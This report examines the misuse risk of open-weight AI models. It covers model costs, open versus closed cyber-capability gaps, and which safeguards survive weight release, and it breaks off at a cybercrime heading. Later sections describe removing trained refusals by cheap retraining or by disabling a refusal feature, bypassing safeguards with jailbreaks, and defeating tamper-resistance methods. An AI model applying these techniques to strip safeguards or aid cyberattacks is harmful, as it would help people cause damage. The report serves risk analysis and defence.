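If a server of eight H100s could handle 64 agents on a one-trillion-weight model, 1,000 agents would need 16 servers and cost about $366,000 a month. Sixty-four agents per server is probably optimistic if they work with long texts, since sharing 140 gigabytes of working memory would leave each with only about two. The operation would still be tiny compared with those of the large developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, or over $3 billion a month, although that includes training.

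Users of open-weight models can also pay a hosting company by the token. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another, compared with about $85 for two closed ones. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could hardly use a reputable host, and would have to rent or buy servers.

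### Adapting an existing model

Full further training changes every weight, so the machines have to hold the weights, the pending changes to them and some running averages. Together these typically take about 16 bytes per weight. A model with one trillion weights would need about 16,000 gigabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, plus working memory. Renting 200 H100s costs about $18,800 a day.

The computation itself is surprisingly cheap. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so training K2 on another billion tokens, the length of several thousand books, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula to turn operations into money:

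cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per accelerator-hour

They put the peak speed of an H800, a version of the H100, at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and assume that developers achieve 15 to 35 percent of it in ordinary training. At 25 percent of peak and $3.92 per accelerator-hour, the billion tokens would take about 216 accelerator-hours and cost about $850. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, uses the hardware less efficiently and would cost more per operation.

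So a holder would mostly be paying to have enough memory for a short time. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of all the DeepSeek-V4 models' weights on a Huawei SuperPOD, a large cluster of Chinese accelerators that an individual is unlikely to own. Cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, so they need little more memory than running the model.

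Further training of a small model can cost almost nothing. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions made s1-32B by training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $27 at today's rental prices. In Epoch AI's data, s1-32B scored 59.6 on GPQA-Diamond, up from 47.0 for the original model. Part of the gain came from making the model reason for longer before answering. The researchers also had to choose the examples well, which took more of their time than the training did.

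### Training from nothing

DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, that comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, which include a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per accelerator-hour, the run would take 8 to 18 million accelerator-hours and cost $12 million to $55 million. It would take about three months on 5,000 accelerators running at 25 percent of their peak speed. Lower-precision arithmetic would reduce the cost, while the training that follows this first long run would add to it.

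The final training run is only a small part of what developers spend. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and about 10 percent of that went to final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Two much smaller Chinese companies had to disclose their figures when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai $216 million, with final runs accounting for about 23 and 12 percent respectively. If a run like DeepSeek's costs $25 million, these shares suggest a total of between $110 million and $260 million.

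A newcomer might avoid some of that. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can skip many of the experiments by learning from publications and rumours or by distilling a leading model. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu don't consider evidence from only three companies strong either way.

Developers also have to pay staff. An earlier study by Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing frontier models to research staff, 47 to 67 percent to hardware and 2 to 6 percent to energy. DeepSeek's report on V3, the model before V4, lists well over a hundred authors. The most expensive training runs cost much more than V4's. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data to July 2026 to estimate their cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023.

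### Could a non-state actor build one?

Many people conclude from such figures that only states and large companies can build advanced models, so criminals and terrorists must rely on released or stolen ones. Cost alone would not rule out every criminal group, since the most profitable ransomware groups have taken in more than $100 million. But such a group would also have to rent thousands of accelerators for months from companies that check who their customers are, and hire scores of specialists without any of them revealing the project. Even legitimate developers often have state support. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a Korean model with 688 billion weights that came out of a government programme for "sovereign" AI.

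The opposing argument is that all of these costs fall over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives two examples. Training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

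Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on computing for its training. Performance depends on how many operations a dollar buys, which depends on the hardware, and how much performance those operations produce, which depends on the training methods. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"), and a given budget buys more performance (the "performance effect"). They took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

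Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model's performance passes a certain level. A large developer reaches that level first. A company with a moderate budget reaches it later without spending more than before, and eventually an individual does too. By then the large developer is well beyond it.

Both sides can accept this model, because one means the best systems of the day and the other means a fixed level of ability. For misuse, the fixed level usually matters more. A model that can help with a certain crime stays just as useful to the criminal when someone else builds a better one, unless defenders can use the better model to protect themselves. Pilz and colleagues think this may work in cybersecurity, where defenders could use a stronger model to find software weaknesses before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good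 model may not easily find a cure for an agent that someone designed with a worse one.

The model also assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods and keeps spending the same amount, though Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true. The largest developers have increased their budgets fastest and increasingly keep their methods secret. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that some methods help much more at large scale. It estimates that the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, makes training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale, and finds that other improvements of this kind do little for small models or even harm them. A small group would therefore gain less from published research than the headline figures suggest.

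The dispute has little practical importance while developers keep publishing their models. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so almost nobody outside the industry has a reason to spend $25 million training their own. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents another open-weight model, with 375 billion weights, that beats a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of tool use but is much weaker at advanced science. The cost of building a model would matter if developers stopped these releases, or if someone wanted an ability that every developer had deliberately left out.

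### How fast training gets cheaper

In that case, the speed at which training costs fall would matter most. Published estimates range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 per year, partly because they measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which covers language models from 2012 to 2023. It considers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a US research institute that works on AI risk, summarises that paper's result as a threefold reduction each year in the computation needed for a given ability. MIRI's own estimate is a 16- to 60-fold reduction each year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes training after pre-training, and follows the most efficient models at each date.

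Old and new models are rarely given the same tests. To compare them, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used statistics to put many tests and models on a single scale. Epoch AI combined its index of this kind with data on model training and found that reaching the same ability takes about six times less computation each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the price of running models, which matters to users, not builders. It found that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, because of competition and better hardware as well as better methods.

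The last column below shows how long it would take, at each rate, for the cost of a training run to fall from $25 million today to $1 million. RAND assumed that a major criminal group would spend at most $1 million on one theft.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Yearly reduction | From $25 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times | 2.9 years |
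| Epoch AI | Training frontier models to a given index score | About 6 times | 1.8 years |
| MIRI | All training, most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 9 to 14 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a given test score | 5 to 10 times | Does not apply |

These times cover the final run only, and they assume that the builder already knows how to do it.

MIRI's figure is probably too high for somebody who wants a generally capable model, because it depends on unusually efficient models, which are often efficient only at what the tests measure. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, listed at 1.8 trillion weights, scored 31.0 on GPQA-Diamond in June 2023. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33.0 with 14 billion weights, about 99 percent fewer. But on LMArena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, GPT-4 was still clearly ahead,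 by 1,275 points to 1,201.

A commenter on MIRI's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong raised another objection, arguing that training costs no longer represent the whole cost of an ability. Recent models get better results by reasoning at length before they answer, so a builder who saves on training may then pay more to run the model.

The lower estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a group that read every published paper would still lack much of what made training more efficient, because developers such as Moonshot keep their data secret. Some of the best data also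 come from other models' outputs, so the group would again depend on a large developer's work. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot claims that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That figure is unverified, but it is much closer to 3 than to 60.

Computing power has not become cheaper lately, though Pilz and colleagues reported that the amount a dollar buys doubled about every two years. SemiAnalysis' H100 price index fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to about $2.80 in 2025, then stopped falling. Contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. For now, any savings for a would-be builder would have to come from better methods and data.

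### What computing still limits

A third view is that many people can get an advanced model, but computing power will still limit how much they can do with it. The market in 2026 gives this some support. SemiAnalysis lists H100s without a contract as sold out from February to April, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to rent. In November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 30 percent of H100 listings and 10 percent of B300 listings, although many of the others gave no stock information. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

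A shortage of this kind makes it hard to assemble thousands of accelerators, but a single server can usually be bought or rented at some price. Whether the shortage protects anyone depends on the crime. Deceiving a million people individually takes a great deal of computation, but looking for one flaw in one company's software may take only a server and a few weeks. More accelerators also don't replace the hands-on skills that some crimes require, such as those needed to make a weapon.

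Criminals can also avoid paying by using a stolen cloud account. Thieves with stolen access to hosted models have run up charges of $100,000 in a day, which would be enough to rent about 130 servers with eight H100s each for that long. The provider would probably notice and close the account, so this suits short bursts better than steady work.

The limit also changes over time. If the price of reaching a given test score keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a server that can do 64 tasks at once today may do several hundred equally difficult ones next year. Defenders benefit from the same change and have far more machines. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could defend others by running more copies of a model, or faster ones, even after attackers have an equally good model. Computing power therefore seems to protect better against mass use than against a small group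 with a single target.

### Whether skilled staff are still needed

A group that rents computing power does not have to buy, house or cool machines, but it still needs people who know how to use them. How much expertise it needs depends greatly on whether it is running a model or building one.

Running a popular open-weight model on the hardware its developer recommends is routine, because free software automates most of it. Unusual hardware takes more skill. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* describes running a model on older AMD chips, where part of the work was getting it to give correct outputs. A stolen closed model might be even harder to run, because free software may not support its architecture.

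Building a model takes experience that few people have. Pilz and colleagues describe training on very large clusters as a difficult engineering problem, and note that methods have spread mainly through employees changing companies since developers stopped publishing them. Some of the expertise is now available as software. Alongside K3, Moonshot AI published six engineering projects, including a library for dividing a model's expert subnetworks among accelerators and the system used to train K3 on agent tasks. K3 wrote two of the six, which Moonshot describes as demonstrations, not products.

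AI agents may make up for missing staff, but only in part as of late 2026. In November, Epoch tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch's work is research and analysis, so this is only indirect evidence about training models. Its *Data Insights* also report that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month. Those researchers evidently find the agents useful, but they are also among the people best able to notice an agent's mistakes.

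A criminal group without such people could probably still rely on agents to set up a server or do a small round of further training, where a failed attempt costs a few hundred dollars and can be repeated the next day. Relying on them for a full training run would be riskier. Renting 5,000 H100s for two months costs about $29 million, and a group that discovered a serious error only at the end would have to find that money again.

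## What openly released models can do, and which safeguards survive release

The best open-weight models of 2026 perform about as well as closed models did four to eight months earlier, and some can attack a weakly defended computer network on their own. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or block its users, so the only safeguards sure to come with every copy are those in the weights, and people with a copy can change the weights.

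### How to measure a capability gap

A capability gap is the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. Researchers measure it by giving both kinds of model the same tests and comparing the release dates of two with similar scores. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026. On one set of tests it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so the gap on those tests was four months.

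How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the tests. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long open models took to match leading closed ones. The gap was four months on an index that combines eight tests of subjects such as maths and coding, and up to eight months on tests of how long a task a model can complete. AISI suggests that developers of open models may tune them more heavily for well-known tests, or that these models struggle more with long tasks.

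This method has to leave out closed models that no open model has matched yet. If the newest closed models take unusually long to match, the average gap will look too short until open models match them.

Other researchers first combine many tests into one scale. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, uses a scale on which 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

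ratio of the odds = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If the stronger model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points behind has about a 9 percent chance. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, a gap of six months, and matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, a gap of four months.

How much weaker an open model is depends on both how many months it trails closed models and how fast closed models are improving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which measured cyber ability by how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Lyptus found that this task length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. If both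 figures are right, the best open model at any time can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

### AISI's cyber study of July 2026

AISI published its first study of the cyber gap in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, and compared them with earlier closed models.

The first part consisted of 70 tasks that each tested a narrow skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI classed 18 as suitable for technically trained people with little security knowledge, 25 for people with one to three years' experience in security, 19 for people with three to ten years' and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four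 months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part used a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, starting with access to the network. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier.

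On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyber tasks. V4-Pro therefore trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on this test, although AISI puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The gap has probably narrowed, but the evidence is limited to two models in 2026 and internal tests from 2025 that AISI has not published in full.

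The open models were also cheaper to use.

| What AISI compared | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 |
| One task that both models always solved | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| One task that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the range about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro had failed by chance, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

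AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The ranges also have no defenders who respond to an attack, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI did not tune its setup to the open models, however, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that the results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026.

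### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 that same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted. For the comparison, the testers switched off the outer safeguards of the American closed models, so the scores measure what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

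One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model receives a version of V8 with a known flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It scores points for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, K3 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent. The American models reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 never reached it, so all its points came from earlier stages. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on the same test two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between published scores don't mean much.

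K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten. With only ten runs, K3's true success rate could be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Mythos Preview, the first closed model to complete the range, had done so only three months before.

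### GLM-5.3 and later tests

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Anthropic tested the model and concluded that it could build complete exploits without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks so far. CAISI put the gap at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model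 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or five in every 41, while the best American models in the joint assessment averaged 20 in 41. If both tests counted success the same way, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with April's Mythos Preview but was still far behind July's best closed models.

GLM-5.3 was also well behind the closed frontier in other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it trails by 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's cyber index. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

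| Measured by | Open-weight models | Type of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models up to October 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models up to early 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
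| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates differ on whether open models are further behind at cyber tasks than in general. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest that the gap is smaller at cyber tasks, while Epoch's suggest that it is larger.

An attacker may not need the best model. When Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox security fix, the code gives clues to the flaw, and the fix can take a while to reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes, and it built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. An attacker could have read a user's files and stolen their passwords just by getting the user to open a malicious page. The attack took about $1,000 of computing.

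Closed models have moved ahead again. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, with stronger security and no planted route for an attack. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although it had been the best model on The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. No open model has reached Astra's level yet, so how long that will take is unknown.

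### Why a cyber gap says nothing about biology

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Developers train models differently for hacking and biology, which is one reason for caution. A model can practise hacking thousands of times while software checks each attempt immediately, but many answers in biology can only be checked in a laboratory. A developer can also keep dangerous biology out of the training data without making the model much worse at programming. An open model might therefore be four months behind at hacking and much further behind, or not behind at all, in biology.

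The existing science tests don't settle this. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. But a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still be little help to someone whose experiment has failed. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

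A useful comparison would give open and closed models the same practical tasks. AISI tests models on writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment went wrong, and the best models outperform people with doctorates at troubleshooting. The published results track the best models of each period but do not report the gap between open and closed models.

### Which safeguards end when the weights are released

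The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. According to Axios, Z.ai also gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals came with every copy of the weights once Z.ai published them.

| Safeguard | How it works | After the weights are public |
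|---|---|---|
| Approving users | The developer decides who gets access | Ends |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer looks for misuse and shuts out the people responsible | Ends for anyone who runs their own copy |
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate software blocks dangerous material | Ends unless whoever runs the model keeps them |
| Repairs | The developer closes loopholes as people find them | Ends for existing copies |
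| Withdrawal | The developer shuts the model down | Ends |
| Trained refusals | The model has learned to decline certain requests | Stay until somebody removes them |
| Filtered training data | The model never learned certain material | Stays, but users can supply the material |
| Training against tampering | The weights make harmful retraining harder | Stays, but often fails |

A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters and ban customers. These measures protect against misuse through that host, but anyone it turns away can use another host or run the model on a rented server.

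Safeguards on closed models fail too. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, and each method worked for a wide range of harmful requests. But between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. A developer can also fix a closed model after such a test, whereas existing copies of an open model keep the weakness.

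### How easily trained refusals come off

Trained refusals often don't stop cyber misuse, even when nobody has tampered with them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used published jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits in 10 ExploitBench tasks. A security professional might legitimately ask for the same work, so it is hard to judge from the task alone whether a model should help. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks at first, but complied when AISI asked again.

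People who have the weights can also remove a model's refusals. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which has 70 billion weights, so that it almost never refused harmful requests. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a likely reason this works. They studied 13 open models and found that refusal depended on one narrow feature of each model's internal calculations, which someone can disable while leaving most of the model's abilities intact.

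Newer models have the same weakness. Anthropic made an altered version of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals, and Kumari reports that it could still do most normal tasks. Fasano and colleagues got around the unaltered model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the test. The same attacks did not work on Anthropic's models with their safeguards on.

Removing refusals does not teach a model anything new. A model that never learned how to do something dangerous will then respond to the request, but its answer will be poor. This is why developers filter dangerous material out of the training data.

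### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of the models, they first filtered the training data to remove texts that might help somebody make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and in one version they then used a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

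The filtered models did little better than chance on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material, but the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier protections, which developers add after the main training, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

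The computing for such an attack would still be cheap. By the earlier cost formula, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 14 hours on a single H100, or about $55 in rental fees. Even for a model as large as Kimi K2, the computing would cost only a few hundred dollars. It is harder to collect the text, about two thousand books' worth, and to know which of it is correct. A group of trained biologists might manage that, but a lone beginner probably could not.

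A filtered model's main weakness is that it can still use dangerous information when somebody puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second protection, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, helped against this, but no combination they tried withstood retraining and supplied information when the two were used together. Their models were also very small by 2026 standards. A model a hundred times larger might work out the missing facts from related science that the filter left in.

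Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can remove papers on a few dangerous viruses from the training data without losing much that most users want. But exploiting software requires the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, so a filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably make the model worse at programming. AISI, some of whose researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says it is still unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice.

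### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can instead train a finished model so that harmful retraining does not work well. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues developed one such method, called TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They first suppressed the model's dangerous knowledge. They then repeatedly simulated an attacker who retrains a copy to bring it back, measured how far the attacker got, and adjusted the original weights so that the next attack would achieve less. Training on ordinary tasks continued alongside this to keep the model useful. In simplified form, the training tries to minimise:

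total = a × (dangerous ability after a simulated attack) + b × (errors on ordinary tasks)

The numbers a and b set how much usefulness the developer will give up for protection.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and tested it with 28 attacks, some of them thousands of steps long. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, the attacked model averaged about 31 percent, compared with about 70 percent for an unprotected model and 25 percent for guessing. TAR also lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge from about 67 to 55 percent, a loss few developers would accept in a product.

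TAR was also less durable than these results suggested. Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues tested it and a similar method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), and found that small changes to the attacks could defeat them. Some of these changes were no greater than the random differences between two runs of the same training. Because defenders can simulate only some attacks in advance, an attacker can keep trying variations until one works.

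Filtering training data has probably lasted longer because the model never learned the dangerous material. TAR is applied to a model that has already learned it, and is meant to keep that knowledge from coming back. TAR could still be useful when a developer discovers a dangerous ability only after training, since filtering would then mean retraining the model from scratch.

### Testing the worst case before release

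Others can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the version its developer plans to publish may underestimate the danger. OpenAI tried to account for this before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 117 billion weights, in August 2025. It trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks, as a skilled attacker might. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

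For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it not to refuse and to solve problems relevant to making a biological threat. The browser mattered because OpenAI had filtered some dangerous material out of the training data, and a model that can search may find that material online. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in which it had to break into a system.

Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below "High", the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards, in both areas. The retrained version was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

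The test is most informative when it shows that a model can be made dangerous. If a few specialists can do this in a few weeks, others can too, and the developer finds out while it can still withhold the weights. A reassuring result is harder to interpret because somebody else may find a better method. OpenAI had more computing power and expertise than most attackers, but attackers can take as long as they like.

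The same weights can also become more useful without retraining. AISI spent two weeks improving the agent software around one model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. According to The Decoder, Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and tasks that take an expert 10.5 hours with ten million. A developer's test would therefore have to leave a margin for better software and larger token budgets in the years after release.

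A worst-case test would also have to use a version of the model with its refusals already removed. Z.ai spent its two-week delay testing GLM-5.3 and strengthening its controls, but stronger refusals help only until somebody removes them, and Anthropic had weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by the end of September.

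## What criminals, terrorist groups and lone actors have done with these models

A model may help with a crime but make little difference, because the criminal could have managed without it. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. In 2025 and 2026, criminals, activists and state-linked groups used AI models for hacking and fraud, and most of the publicly known cases involved closed models. Offenders also used AI to make growing numbers of sexual images of children. Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack carried out with a model's help.

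### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a six-step procedure. An assessor first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, for example, because writing malware and searching for software flaws need separate analyses. The assessor then finds out how much of this harm already happens without open models and what already protects people from it, before estimating what an open model adds. The last two steps are to consider how easily defenders could adapt and to state what remains uncertain.

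Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples, with very different results.

| Step | Searching software for flaws | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know, or public figures |
| Already possible | Free tools had automated much of the search for years | People used Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
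| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| What open models add | No known malicious use | People without any skill can make images of a chosen person |
| New defences | Defenders can run the same search on their own software | Authorities can act against specially adapted models, but can't recall the general ones |
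| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing old models even if new ones are safer |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. Those six could still be right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it.

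The quantity an assessor is after can be put roughly like this:

marginal risk = (attempts × chance of success × damage per success) with the model − the same product without it

Suppose 100 groups attempt a crime each year and five succeed. A model that doubles either the number of attempts or each group's chance of success adds five successes a year. In the first case defenders face more attempts of the kind they already see, while in the second some groups succeed that would have failed without the model.

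The result depends heavily on what "without the model" means. Kapoor and colleagues allow several comparisons, including one with a closed model offered through an API, whose safeguards may also fail. Another natural comparison for a leaked model is with the open-weight models already in circulation. If the leaked model is no better than a model anyone can download, the leak adds little to the risk of misuse.

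### Cybercrime

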